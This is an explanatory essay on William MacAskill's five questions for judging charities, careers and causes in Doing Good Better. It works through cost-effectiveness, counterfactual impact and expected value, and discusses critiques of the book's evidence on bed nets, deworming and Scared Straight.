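# MacAskill's five questions for judging ways to do good

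## The book, its five questions and what they assume

*Doing Good Better* (2015), by the philosopher William MacAskill, is a guide to choosing between ways of helping other people, written for general readers. It also introduces effective altruism, the project of using evidence and reasoning to benefit others as much as possible, and the movement around that project. MacAskill sets out five questions to ask about any charity, career, purchase or cause. A cause here is a broad problem area, such as malaria or factory farming. The book begins with a charity whose backers had not asked such questions.

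The PlayPump is a playground roundabout that pumps groundwater into a storage tank as children spin it. Trevor Field, a South African who worked in advertising, bought the patent and installed the first one in 1995. The World Bank gave the project an award in 2000, and a later American grant of $16.4 million funded a campaign to install four thousand pumps across Africa by 2010. By 2009 Field's charity had installed eighteen hundred. UNICEF and a Swiss development consultancy, SKAT, each published a damning report. A roundabout that pumps water needs constant force, so children tired of it quickly, and the women of the village often ended up pushing it themselves. Many pumps broke down within months, and villagers could not repair them. An ordinary hand pump of the same cylinder size delivered 1,300 litres an hour, five times as much as the PlayPump. The PlayPump cost $14,000, four times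 the price of the hand pump, so a dollar spent on hand pumps bought about twenty times the pumping capacity.

Two of MacAskill's questions, how much the villagers would gain and whether the same money could do more elsewhere, would have been enough to rule out the PlayPump. But it is an easy case. The hand pump is cheaper and delivers more water, and the same villagers drink the water either way, so nobody has to decide whether one person's gain outweighs another's. The questions help only people who can find out the answers, and the donors lacked the facts. MacAskill points out that without the two investigations the charity would have looked to its supporters like a terrific success, because people who give to a bad charity, unlike people who invest in a bad company, seldom hear that it failed.

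MacAskill was an associate professor at Oxford from 2015 to 2024 and is now a senior research fellow at Forethought, according to the organisation's profile *William MacAskill*. He also helped to found several of the movement's organisations. His website for *Doing Good Better* lists them, including Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities, and the careers adviser 80,000 Hours. The book is partly an attempt to recruit readers to the movement, and its cheerful tone suits that purpose.

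In the book's opening chapter, MacAskill argues that people in rich countries can achieve a great deal. The next five chapters cover one question each, and four more apply the questions to charities, consumption, careers and causes. The chapter on causes uses a related scheme of scale, neglectedness and tractability, which people in the movement call the ITN framework. An appendix restates the questions and the checklists. In January 2026, Guardian Faber published a tenth-anniversary paperback, MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* (2026), with a new foreword.

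### The five questions

In the introduction MacAskill pairs each question with a mistake it should prevent:

1. **"How many people benefit, and by how much?"** The mistake is to spend time or money on activities that do not, in the end, make anyone better off.
2. **"Is this the most effective thing you can do?"** The mistake is to settle for a "merely good" activity when a much better one is available.
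3. **"Is this area neglected?"** The mistake is to join a crowded field, where other people have already taken the outstanding opportunities.
4. **"What would have happened otherwise?"** The mistake is to do good work that would have gone ahead without you.
5. **"What are the chances of success, and how good would success be?"** The mistake is to handle uncertainty badly, for instance by always taking a small guaranteed benefit over a long shot with a very large payoff.

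Answering the five questions requires some terms from economics. Health economists measure the benefits of longer or healthier life in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is one year of life in full health or the equivalent, such as two years at half health. Cost-effectiveness is the good done per dollar or hour spent.

The marginal effect of a gift is the difference the next dollar or hour makes, as opposed to the average for all those already spent. Amia Srinivasan, in *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, a 2015 review of the book for the *London Review of Books*, explains the idea with coffee, which may matter a lot to you, though after three cups you will not care as much about a fourth. Charity similarly has diminishing returns, as each further dollar tends to achieve less because the best opportunities are funded first.

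The counterfactual effect of an action is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would have done the same job or made the same gift.

Expected value is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes. Giving What We Can's review of *Doing Good Better* (2015) gives the example of a coin flip that pays $2 on heads and costs $1 on tails. Its expected value is half of $2 minus half of $1, or 50 cents, although no single flip pays that amount.

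### The 100x Multiplier

MacAskill's reason for people in rich countries to go to this trouble is that they should expect to do at least a hundred times as much for others as for themselves with the same money. He calls this rule of thumb the "100x Multiplier".

The argument starts from surveys in which people rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. Both within and between countries, the ratings rise by the same amount each time income doubles. A typical American worker earned $28,000 a year when MacAskill wrote, so that worker would need an extra $28,000 to get the same rise in satisfaction that a very poor Indian farmer gets from an extra $220. The first sum is about 127 times the second, a ratio MacAskill rounds down to a hundred.

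The same result holds for single dollars. If each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, then well-being rises with the logarithm of income, and the value of one more dollar is proportional to 1 divided by income. Someone with 127 times the income gets 1/127 of the benefit from an extra dollar.

The multiplier depends heavily on the shape of that curve. If the value of an extra dollar fell only with the square root of income, the multiplier would be about 11. The survey data support the logarithm, and MacAskill adds that other methods support the conclusion at least as well. But the graph compares people who already have different incomes, which is weaker evidence than following people after someone raises their income. The comparison also depends on a point on the scale meaning the same to an American as to an Indian farmer.

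The $220 needs care too. A person exactly on the book's extreme-poverty line of $1.50 a day, in American purchasing power, has about $550 a year, and against that income the ratio is about 51. To get from there to 127, the farmer must be poorer than the line, or a dollar must buy more in India than in America. (It generally does.)

Finally, MacAskill's "at least" goes further than this arithmetic supports, because the arithmetic assumes that the whole dollar reaches the recipient. A real charity has costs, so it beats the multiplier only if it does something that helps poor people more than giving them the money would. MacAskill's example is treating schoolchildren for intestinal worms. Still, a multiplier of 50, or of 11, would be a strong reason to consider giving abroad before giving at home.

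### Adding up benefits

The multiplier relies on the main assumption behind the five questions, that benefits to different people can be compared and added. On this view, ten people who each gain one healthy year count for as much as one person who gains ten. 80,000 Hours' *What is social impact?* (2023) tentatively says that making a difference is about promoting "total expected wellbeing", considered impartially. "Total" means that well-being is added up across people, and "impartially" means that nobody's well-being counts for more because of who they are.

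The questions also assume that an option that does more good is better than one that does less. Question two makes no sense without this assumption. Srinivasan argues that it leaves effective altruists with a dilemma. If they must do the most good possible, their view is radical, and might require them to earn money to donate instead of comforting a bereaved friend. If they need only make things better, every decent person already agrees with them. *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (MacAskill, 2019) offers a reasonable answer. It applies maximising only to the resources a person has set aside for doing good and leaves open how much that should be, so someone can comfort the friend and still want this year's donation to do as much good as possible.

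The objection to adding up benefits is harder to answer. Srinivasan discusses MacAskill's visit to a hospital in Addis Ababa that treats women with fistula, an injury from childbirth. The women hugged and thanked him, but he decided not to give to the foundation that supports the hospital. He believed he could help people more elsewhere, and that favouring the women he happened to have met "would be unfair to those I could have helped more". Srinivasan asks whether it isn't just as unfair that these women have a condition too costly to be "worth" funding. MacAskill takes fairness to mean giving everyone's interests the same weight, which adding up benefits does. Srinivasan is concerned with the person who loses out because helping her is expensive, and whose case counts in the total only as a poor use of money.

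A defender of the book replied in the forum post *Thread for discussing critical review of Doing Good Better* that QALYs are only one way to compare outcomes, and that "good" in the book means the welfare of sentient beings, of which health is one part. This correction is fair, but welfare, like QALYs, has to be compared and added.

In *Effective Altruism and Its Critics*, Iason Gabriel makes the complaint more precise. He distinguishes a thin version of effective altruism from a thick one. The thin version is the view that we should do the most good we can, with no commitment about what the good is. Many of the movement's judgements rely on the thick version, in which the good is welfare, the aim is to maximise total welfare, and the tools are measurement and cost-effectiveness analysis. Gabriel argues that the thick version gives no independent weight to equality, urgent claims or rights,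 and he tests each with a case.

- **Equality.** A donor can split money equally between two needy villages that know nothing of each other, or give it all to one of them and produce a marginally greater gain. The thick version offers no reason to split it.
- **Urgent claims.** One programme lifts literate men in towns out of extreme poverty. Another works with illiterate widows and disabled people in the countryside, who are worse off and harder to help, and raises total welfare by less. The thick version picks the men.
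- **Rights.** Dangerous factories are lifting many people out of poverty and killing some of their workers. Campaigners could win safety laws, at the price of jobs. Gabriel expects most effective altruists to refuse to back the campaign, since the wages outweigh the deaths.

### Does MacAskill's reply cover question one?

In the 2019 paper, MacAskill replies that critics have mistaken a project for a moral theory. He writes that effective altruism is not "a complete account of the moral life". It takes well-being as a working assumption about what to promote, respects side constraints (limits on what one may do even for a good end), and does not hold that the good equals the sum of well-being. Egalitarians can therefore take part, as can prioritarians, who think a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. But MacAskill concedes that people in the movement are unlikely to work on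 correcting an injustice if they believe they could do more good overall through other work that leaves it in place.

This works as a defence of the definition, but it does less for the wording of question one. The answer to "How many people benefit, and by how much?" is two numbers, which can only be used to calculate a total. Suppose each of Gabriel's anti-poverty programmes reaches a hundred people, and the men gain ten units of well-being each while the widows and disabled people gain eight. The totals are 1,000 and 800, so the men's programme ranks higher. A prioritarian who multiplies the worse-off group's gains by more than 1.25 would reverse the ranking, but would first need to know how badly off each group was to begin with, which the question doesn't cover. None of the five questions covers the means used, so a side constraint has to come from somewhere else.

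"By how much" favours the poor only because an extra dollar does more for them, and that reason no longer applies when everyone being compared is very poor. As Gabriel notes, some disabled people get less well-being from the same resources, so judging by total well-being alone counts against helping them.

MacAskill has a better defence in the size of the differences between charities. He reports that the best are hundreds of times more effective than merely good ones. If so, giving double or triple weight to the worst off will seldom change which charity ranks first, and Gabriel's cases about equality and urgent need matter mainly when two options are close. In close cases, Gabriel suggests using equality and priority to break ties, or building extra weight for the worse off into the analysis. Srinivasan also grants that the calculation could include values such as justice. Question one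 therefore needs only a small change, which is to ask also who benefits and how badly off they are now. Rights need a separate check on who is harmed, because weighting the benefits doesn't show this.

A better-worded question may not be enough for people whose aim is justice itself. Crisp and Pummer (2020) describe a parallel movement, "Effective Justice", that could rest on a similar philosophical basis. Effective altruism has also not always been presented as only a project. *Effective Altruism*, a paper from the Global Priorities Institute, which MacAskill cofounded, repeats that it is a project but then argues that we have a duty to try to do the most good we can with the resources we owe to others, without violating anyone's rights. Someone who accepts that duty cannot treat the total good as optional, and has more reason to care about what the first question leaves out.

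The questions are easier to use in a different order from the book's. Questions one, two and five come first here because they are used to estimate what an option is worth: the benefit it brings, how that compares with the alternatives, and its chance of success. Questions three and four are used to correct that estimate for what other people are already doing or would do anyway, so they come afterwards.

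## Estimating the benefit, the alternatives and the chance of success

### Counting the benefit

Answering question one requires knowing how many people gain, how much, and for how long. For health programmes, QALYs combine the size of the gain with its duration. Health economists score a state of health between 0 (as bad as death) and 1 (full health), then multiply the score by the years a person spends in that state. Srinivasan cites an example from the book, in which a year with AIDS and no antiretroviral drugs scores 0.5.

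Suppose the drugs raise that score to 0.9 and extend a patient's remaining life from five years to ten. Without the drugs the patient would have 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 QALYs, and with them 10 × 0.9 = 9. The gain is 6.5 QALYs, of which 2 come from better health in the first five years and 4.5 from the five extra years. A clinic that spends $26,000 to treat forty such patients produces 260 QALYs at $100 each.

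Charities know how many nets or pills they hand out, but not how many people would have fallen ill without them, so it is easy to count the wrong thing. GiveWell (2017), an American organisation that researches charities and recommends a few, discusses a claim by Nothing But Nets that $100 saves ten lives, because a bed net costs $10. That would be true only if every net prevented a death.

A better estimate starts from the death rate. According to GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC*, malaria would kill about 0.88% of children under five each year without nets in the parts of the Democratic Republic of the Congo that the grant covers. A year of effective protection cuts a child's risk of dying from malaria by 24% to 56%, depending on the location. So of 1,000 unprotected children, about nine would die of malaria in a year, and nets would save two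 to five of them. Nets also wear out. More than 80% of babies sleep under one in the months after a distribution, but about half do after two years and about a fifth after three.

### Comparing with the best alternative

The best-known comparison in the book is between bed nets and treatment for Kaposi's sarcoma, a cancer that often affects people with HIV. MacAskill finds that a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys nets, does five hundred times as much good as the same sum spent on the cancer. The treatment yields 0.02 QALYs per $1,000, which is $50,000 per QALY, while nets yield one for $100. (Early British printings had 0.2, a misprint corrected by MacAskill, in *Errata for Doing Good Better*.)

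The bed-net figure comes from GiveWell, and the cancer figure matches one in the second edition of *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries* (DCP2), a 2006 survey of health programmes. Toby Ord, the philosopher who founded Giving What We Can, charted 108 programmes from that survey by how many disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) each prevented per $1,000. A DALY is a unit of lost health, and preventing one is roughly the same as gaining a QALY. The programmes ranged from 0.02 to 300, and treatment for Kaposi's sarcoma prevented the fewest.

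The median programme on the list yielded 5 QALYs per $1,000. Nets, at $100 per QALY, yield 10, so on these figures they are only twice as good as a typical programme. The factor of five hundred comes from comparing them with the worst. MacAskill's best defence against the objection from justice was that the gaps between charities are too large for extra weight on the worst off to change the ranking. A twofold gap weakens that defence, because extra weight could easily reverse it.

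The list is unreliable. Its top entry is thirty times as good as nets, and in 2011 GiveWell found that the DCP2 estimate for deworming was too favourable by a factor of about 100. The blogger Alexey Guzey (2018) uses this error as part of his case in *William MacAskill misrepresents much of the evidence underlying his key arguments*. MacAskill argues in the book that choosing the best programmes would still be vitally important even if the highest estimates were fifty times too optimistic. He is right when nets are compared with treatment for Kaposi's sarcoma, since nets would still be ten times better, but an error of that size would put nets far below the median.

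For nets, at least, the estimates have improved. MacAskill put the cost of saving a life at $3,400, enough for 560 nets. The current figures from GiveWell (2021), on a page last updated in November 2025, are averages for grants made from 2022 to 2024:

| Programme | Cost per life saved | Cost per unit delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets | $5,500 | $6 per net |
| Malaria medicine | $4,000 | $7 per child treated |
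| Incentives for immunisation | $4,500 | $146 per additional infant vaccinated |
| Vitamin A supplements | $3,500 | $2 per child |

A net also cost about $6 in 2015, so the rise in the cost of saving a life from $3,400 to $5,500 means GiveWell now thinks it takes about 900 nets. Either the nets now go to places where each one prevents fewer deaths, or GiveWell has revised its model, or both.

Cost-effectiveness varies a lot around the averages. In March 2024 GiveWell made two grants to the same charity for the same malaria medicine. GiveWell expected to save a life for about $3,500 in Borno, Nigeria, and $6,500 in Togo, where treating a child cost twice as much. So question two works best when asked about a particular programme in a particular place.

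GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) gives a newer figure, from GiveWell's largest grant so far. The grant, which GiveWell approved in May 2026, provides $276 million for nets in the Congo and should prevent 67,000 deaths, or one for every $4,100. GiveWell's best guess is that the grant does 16 times as much good per dollar as its benchmark, and the middle half of its range runs from 5.4 to 20.8 times. If all of that uncertainty were about the number of deaths prevented, the cost of preventing one would run from about $3,200 to $12,200, and the true cost could still lie outside that range.

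Some direct evidence also suggests that the nets work as predicted. Congolese provinces distribute nets at different times, so GiveWell could compare child deaths in nearby households on opposite sides of a provincial border, where only one side had recently received nets. It found that the campaigns reduced malaria infections and child deaths. An independent researcher has repeated the analysis, and GiveWell is reviewing the results.

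Nobody can compare an option with every possible alternative, so GiveWell compares everything with one benchmark, the value of giving cash to people who live on $2.15 a day. As of May 2026, it funds programmes that it thinks do at least six times as much good per dollar. A donor can similarly ask whether a charity is likely to do more good per dollar than bed nets. Small differences should not decide the answer, because the estimates are uncertain. GiveWell recently concluded that the cash programme it previously used as its benchmark was three to four times more cost-effective than it had thought, even though that programme is one of the simplest to evaluate.

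### Allowing for the chance of success

Question five matters most when an option will probably fail but would do a great deal of good if it worked. MacAskill's example is voting. One vote hardly ever decides a national election, but when it does, the whole country gets a different government. The expected value of a vote is the chance that it decides the election, multiplied by the benefit to all citizens if the better side wins.

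Suppose the better government is worth $1,000 to each of 300 million Americans, or $300 billion in all. A voter in a very close state might have a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, which makes the vote worth $30,000 to the country. *Vote for Charity's Sake* (Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan, 2008) gives $30,000 to $50,000 for states such as Colorado and New Mexico. In a safe state like California, where the chance in 2008 was closer to one in a billion, the same calculation gives $300.

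The benefit is harder to estimate than the chance. 80,000 Hours' *If you care about social impact, why is voting important?* multiplies the same 1 in 10 million by the $17.5 trillion that the federal government allocates over four years, which gives a voter influence over $1.75 million. But most of that spending would happen under either party, and only the difference between them counts. The $300 billion above rests on the assumptions that this difference is worth about 1.7% of the budget and that the voter knows which side is better. A voter who is only 60% sure has a 40% chance of doing equal harm, so the $30,000 falls to a fifth of that, or $6,000.

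Some small probabilities can be estimated without guesswork. *Utilitarianism and Voting* rejects a model that makes the chance of a decisive vote so low that voting looks pointless. The model also implies that an electoral upset is as unlikely as a one-in-a-million event happening 442 times in a row. Upsets do happen, so the model must be wrong. On better assumptions, the chance of a decisive vote is often greater than one divided by the number of voters.

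The same method applies to donations. Take an illustrative donor with $10,000 and two options:

- **Bed nets.** At a round $5,000 per life, the money saves 2 lives.
- **A political campaign.** It has a 5% chance of success, and success would be worth 100 lives. The expected value is 0.05 × 100 = 5 lives.

The campaign wins, although nineteen times out of twenty it achieves nothing. But its lead depends on the 5%. At 2% the options are equal, and at 1% the campaign is worth one life and the nets are twice as good. (Both figures assume that nobody else would have paid, which questions three and four will correct.)

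The campaigners might have reached 5% by multiplying a 50% chance that a minister takes up the proposal, a 20% chance that parliament then passes it, and a 50% chance that officials enforce it. Each of these estimates could be too high without looking unreasonable on its own. If the true chances are 35%, 15% and 35%, the product is 1.8% and the donor should buy nets.

A better defence is to check the record of similar campaigns. If one in a hundred has succeeded, the donor needs a reason to think that this one has a 5% chance. Someone who gave the record three times as much weight as the campaigners' 5% estimate would settle on 2%, where the options tie. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, argued along these lines in 2011 that donors should not take estimates of expected value literally, and should adjust rough ones towards what is normal for such projects.

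80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* quotes David Anderson, of the Coalition for Evidence-Based Policy, who thinks that perhaps 75% or more of rigorously evaluated social programmes have little or no effect. Some programmes do harm, such as Scared Straight, an American scheme that showed young offenders what prison was like and probably led them to commit more crimes. By one official estimate, each dollar spent on it caused more than $200 of damage. In the $10,000 case, a 3% chance that the campaign backfires and causes 100 deaths would reduce its expected value from five lives saved to two.

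80,000 Hours nevertheless recommends some long shots, since research and political advocacy rarely have rigorous evidence in advance and have sometimes achieved more than anything else. It compares them to venture capital, where one big success pays for many failures. This is a good reason not to reject the campaign just because it will probably fail, but it doesn't support the 5% estimate.

### Deworming and the dispute over its evidence

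Deworming is the book's first example of a programme that works. A charity in Kenya wanted to improve school attendance and test scores, and the economist Michael Kremer helped it test its programmes one at a time. Extra textbooks raised the test scores of only the best pupils. The charity then treated children for intestinal worms, starting in some schools earlier than in others so researchers could compare treated pupils with pupils still waiting for treatment.

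MacAskill reports that deworming cut school absence by a quarter, and that every $100 bought ten years of additional schooling, or about five cents a day. He writes that ten years later, the treated children were working 3.4 more hours a week and earning 20% more than the others.

In 2015, a reanalysis of the Kenyan data and a meta-analysis of deworming trials started a dispute among researchers, which the podcast Maintenance Phase covered in its episode *The Worm Wars*. MacAskill has since written that he could have been clearer about how uncertain the benefits are, and that the evidence on later earnings is more robust than the evidence on attendance. He still thinks deworming is an outstanding programme because it is so cheap. He suggests that if you had a dozen worms in your stomach, you would take a 50-cent pill that gave you a good chance of earning significantly more.

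To be the most effective option, which is the test in MacAskill's second question, deworming has to beat bed nets, not just be better than nothing. That comparison depends heavily on how likely it is that deworming raises long-term income. GiveWell discounts the estimated rise for the chance that it is not real. For example, if there is a one in five chance that the 20% rise is real, a donor should count it as 4%. None of the four programmes in GiveWell's current table is deworming.

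Guzey's essay accuses MacAskill of misrepresenting this evidence in bad faith. The first complaint is that MacAskill dismisses textbooks because they did not raise most pupils' test scores, then praises deworming for raising attendance without mentioning that the deworming trial found no evidence of better test scores either. MacAskill replied that textbooks can only help by improving what children learn in class, whereas deworming could help through health or later earnings. He has a point about textbooks, but he had presented attendance as an educational benefit, and readers needed to know that the extra weeks in school had produced no measurable learning.

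Guzey is also right about the income figure. The 20% increase applies only to people working for wages. An earlier draft, *William MacAskill lies and deliberately misrepresents evidence underlying his key arguments* (Guzey, 2018), puts wage workers at 14% to 16% of the sample and quotes the follow-up study's finding of no effect on average total earnings. Guzey later said this draft contained mistakes. If everyone starts with a similar income, 15% of people earn 20% more and nobody else gains, the average rise is about 3%.

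MacAskill apologised for leaving out the restriction and promised to add it to his errata page, which still doesn't mention it. He also argued that "no effect" was misleading, because incomes outside wage work are hard to measure. Profits among the self-employed were 22% higher in the treated group, but the figures were too noisy for the difference to be statistically significant. He added that the results had held up when GiveWell rechecked the study's data and code. There may well be a real gain, but the study does not establish the one MacAskill described.

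The charge of false precision is only partly fair. Guzey points out that the GiveWell page behind the $3,400 figure warned readers not to take such estimates literally, and that MacAskill nevertheless writes that one doctor's gift of £20,000 was "enough to save ten lives". MacAskill replied that five GiveWell employees had read the relevant passages before publication and were happy with them, and that most of Karnofsky's criticisms had concerned the DCP2 figures. He also warns in the book that its figures are only estimates, and that even the one for nets "should not be taken as gospel". This answers the claim that he misrepresented GiveWell. But readers will remember the ten lives better than the warning, and an error as large as the one at the lower end of GiveWell's 2026 range would reduce the number of lives saved from ten to three or four.

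The criticism is stronger for deworming. MacAskill called the evidence behind the charity Deworm the World "fairly robust". But according to Guzey, GiveWell estimated in 2014 how much money the charity needed to do as much good as saving a life, and its optimistic and pessimistic estimates differed by a factor of 2,118.

MacAskill also conceded to Guzey that he had been unfair to Charity Navigator, a website that rates charities, by implying that chief executives' pay counted towards its ratings. In his errata, MacAskill clarifies a sentence about the Fistula Foundation that could suggest the hospital in Addis Ababa was still its main recipient. The hospital was the main recipient in 2009, when he decided not to give to the foundation, and he explains that his reason was the cost of each operation.

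The errors over deworming and Charity Navigator all made the book's argument look stronger than it was, as one would expect from an author who already believed the conclusion. They don't show bad faith, since a dishonest author would be unlikely to have printed the warnings or shown the passages to GiveWell. Donors can be biased in the same way when they estimate the benefits of a charity they like.

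## Correcting for what other people would do

Question three is about what other people have already spent, which a donor can often look up. To answer question four, the donor has to guess what those people would do without the donation.

### How much other people already spend

Question three matters because of diminishing returns, which MacAskill illustrates with disaster relief. He calculates that aid organisations received $330,000 for every person who died in the 2011 Tōhoku earthquake and tsunami in Japan, a figure that Kinder's *Why you should donate to disaster prevention, not relief* repeats. Foreign aid and philanthropy came to only $15,000 for every death from poverty. *Disaster relief*, a thread on an effective altruism forum, quotes the argument that eighteen thousand children die every day from preventable causes, more than the number of people who died in Tōhoku. Because earthquakes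 attract donations more readily than everyday diseases do, MacAskill expects the next dollar to achieve more against the diseases.

The gap is smaller on newer figures. In *Updated References & Errata*, MacAskill (2025) divides $353 billion a year of aid and international philanthropy by 7.1 million deaths to get about $50,000 per death. The Tōhoku figure is six or seven times that amount, compared with twenty-two times the earlier estimate.

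Money per death is also a poor guide to need. Relief goes to survivors, and the number of dead is weak evidence of how many survivors need shelter or surgery. Much foreign aid pays for things like roads and schools, which prevent few deaths. GiveWell's *Haiti earthquake relief seems less cost-effective than everyday international aid* compares the total given with the number of people affected, which makes more sense. GiveWell still concluded that everyday aid would do more per dollar.

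The costs of rescue teams are better evidence, because they show what the money bought. After the 1988 earthquake in Armenia, an American team pulled out two people alive at a cost of more than $500,000, according to a passage that GiveWell (2008) quotes. The *Disaster relief* thread takes figures for Haiti from a review of humanitarian aid: British search-and-rescue teams cost £250,000 per life saved, and British surgical teams about £2,500. The surgeons were roughly as cost-effective as bed nets. If they still needed funds, a donor who ruled out everything connected with the Haiti earthquake because so much money was arriving would have missed some excellent work.

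The book also compares cancer with malaria. On MacAskill's updated figures, cancer causes 8.8% of the world's ill health and receives $168 billion a year in treatment spending, while malaria causes 1.9% and receives about $1.1 billion. Cancer gets about 34 times as much for the same amount of ill health. But treatment is only a fifth of malaria spending, and someone who buys nets adds to the total. Counting all malaria spending lowers the ratio to about seven, which is still large.

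As a rule of thumb, 80,000 Hours suggests that if two problems are similar in size and one gets ten times the resources, progress on it will be roughly ten times harder. In the 2000s, for example, expanding childhood vaccination in sub-Saharan Africa would have saved a life for about $300 in 2025 dollars. The cheapest programmes now cost around $3,000 per life saved, because organisations such as Gavi, which funds vaccines, have taken most of the cheap opportunities. One exception to the rule is a problem that fewer than a hundred people work on, where an extra person may make the others more productive.

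Spending can also fall. In 2025 GiveWell had to respond to urgent needs that foreign aid cuts had created, according to its *Metrics Report 2025*. MacAskill's $50,000 figure uses 2023 aid data, so it may already be too high.

Diminishing returns apply to work as well as money. Greg Lewis, a British doctor whom MacAskill describes, tried to work out how many lives he would save. Dividing all the benefits of medicine by the number of doctors overstates what an extra doctor adds, because a rich country already has enough doctors to treat the most urgent cases, and an extra one mostly allows it to treat less urgent ones. By the book's estimate, an extra doctor in a rich country saves about four lives over a career.

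### What would have happened anyway

Scared Straight, the prison-visit scheme, looked like a success because participants offended less afterwards, but comparable young people who never took part improved more. Suppose participants went from ten offences a year to seven, while the others went from ten to five. Someone who looked only at participants before and after would conclude that the scheme prevented three offences a year per person, when it actually caused two extra.

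Trials confirm the harm. Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues (2022), in *'Scared Straight' and other juvenile awareness programs for preventing juvenile delinquency*, reviewed nine American trials with 946 participants. They combined seven of these and found that the visits multiplied the odds of offending by about 1.7. If 30% of young people would have offended without a visit, about 42% would offend after one. The margin of error runs from 34% to 50%, so even the lowest estimate is an increase in offending.

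The estimate of more than $200 of damage per dollar is less certain. 80,000 Hours attributes it to a state research institute in Washington, but the Washington State Institute for Public Policy's *Scared Straight* (2012) gives $76, and the institute's *Juvenile awareness programs (including Scared Straight) for court-involved youth* (2023) gives about $630. The visits cost so little, $65 per person in the earlier report and $32 in the later one, that a small change in the cost changes the ratio substantially. The damage per participant, about $5,000 in the earlier report and $20,000 in the later one, is more informative. Any of these figures is enough to reject the scheme.

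Devpolicy's *Brother, can you spare an RCT?* (2016), a review of the book, praises its pages on Scared Straight but objects that randomised controlled trials are much harder to get than MacAskill thinks. They suit only some kinds of aid. For example, nobody can run a political campaign in a random half of fifty similar countries. Even a good trial answers only part of question four. Its control group shows what happens without the programme, but a donor also needs to know whether the programme would have gone ahead without the donation.

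MacAskill's example of somebody who did make a difference is Viktor Zhdanov, his "unknown Ukrainian man". He tells the story in Boing Boing's *The best person who ever lived* (2015). Smallpox killed more than 300 million people in the twentieth century. D. A. Henderson, an American doctor, led the World Health Organization campaign that eradicated it in 1977, and won more than a dozen major awards. But Henderson had filled a vacancy, reluctantly, and somebody else would have filled it otherwise. Zhdanov, a Soviet deputy health minister, had persuaded the organisation to adopt the goal in 1958, and offered 25 million doses of vaccine on his government's behalf. Without him, MacAskill writes, smallpox might not have been eradicated even today. (Gordon Irlam had made the same argument in *In praise of Viktor Zhdanov*, which MacAskill admits he should have cited.)

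If Zhdanov had not proposed eradicating smallpox, someone else would very likely have done so within half a century. MacAskill notes in his corrections that the World Health Organization was already supporting a campaign to eradicate malaria, so the idea of eradicating a disease was not new. More plausibly, Zhdanov brought smallpox eradication forward. At MacAskill's low estimate of 1.5 million deaths prevented each year since eradication, bringing it forward by one year saved 1.5 million lives, and by ten years 15 million, which is the number a commenter gives for Zhdanov in *Who has done the most good?* (2021).

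By the same arithmetic, if Henderson's replacement had taken six months longer, another 750,000 people would have died. So someone can be easy to replace and still make an enormous difference by doing the job slightly better.

### The $10,000 case, corrected

The donor with $10,000 expected bed nets to save two lives, at $5,000 each. Under question three, that estimate holds only if $5,000 is the cost of saving a life with the *next* nets. If the charity has already covered the worst-affected districts and saving a life costs $8,000 in the remaining ones, the donor should expect to save 1.25 lives, before correcting for what other people would do.

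Suppose nets do save a life for every $5,000, but there is a 40% chance that another donor would have paid for the nets that a $10,000 gift buys. In that case the nets would arrive anyway, and the gift frees the other donor's $10,000 for something else. If that money does half as much good there, it saves one life. The expected effect of the gift is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6 lives. A donor who forgot about the freed money would calculate only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 lives.

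To fill in these numbers for a real charity, a donor has to find out three things:

1. What would the charity do with the next $10,000? It should be able to name the distributions that lack money.
2. What happened when it fell short before? It may have cancelled distributions, found another funder or waited. If it would have bought the same nets a year later, the gift mainly buys a year's earlier protection.
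3. What would the other funder have paid for instead? An organisation like GiveWell would probably find something nearly as good, while a less careful donor might not.

The answer to the last question limits how much the correction can matter. If the other funder's money would do as much good elsewhere, the gift is worth two lives however likely that funder was to give in the donor's place. If it would do half as much good, the gift is still worth at least one life.

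The estimate of five lives for the political campaign also assumed that nobody else would fund it. Suppose somebody else might have, and the $10,000 this donation frees up for them would save one life elsewhere. The campaign still beats the nets' 1.6 lives unless the chance that somebody else would have funded it is above 85%. So checking whether the campaign really has a 5% chance of success is a better use of the donor's time than checking for other funders.

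### Replaceability in careers

*Replaceability* (2012), a blog post, sets out the basic argument with a surgeon who performs 4,000 life-saving operations in her career. If she had never become a surgeon, the hospital would have hired someone else. Suppose that replacement would have saved 4,000 people. A surgeon who saves 4,400 then contributes 400 lives, but if she saves only 3,600, 400 more people die than if the hospital had hired the replacement. Early career advice often left out the good that the displaced candidate does in another job.

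In July 2015, just as MacAskill's book came out, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours wrote that the organisation had given this argument too much weight. *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* gives three reasons. An employer that loses its first choice may not fill the post. The first choice may be much better than the second. And the person who would have taken the job is free to do good somewhere else.

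These reasons can change the answer a lot. For example, you might be offered a charity job in which you would do 100 units of good. There is a 70% chance that the charity would otherwise hire someone who would do 90. If you take the job, that person goes to another charity and adds 40 units there.

- Counting only your own work, you add 100.
- Subtracting the replacement's work, and treating the replacement as certain, you add 10.
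- Allowing for the chance of an empty post and for the other person's new job, you add 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × (10 + 40) = 65.

Even 65 may be too low. As *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* points out, the displaced person may displace someone at the second charity, who then improves a third. Nobody can trace such a chain far. Todd advises asking the employer what it would do without you, or relying on things that are easier to judge, such as whether you are good at the job and whether the organisation's work matters.

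People had also used the argument to excuse harmful jobs, saying that someone else would do the same damage. Todd admits that 80,000 Hours had partly defended such jobs this way. But the argument shows only that the true harm is smaller than it looks, and it can still be large. Many moral theories also forbid harming someone who would have been harmed anyway, as in Todd's example of shooting a person just before a hitman does. Question four can't account for that objection, because it compares outcomes regardless of who causes them.

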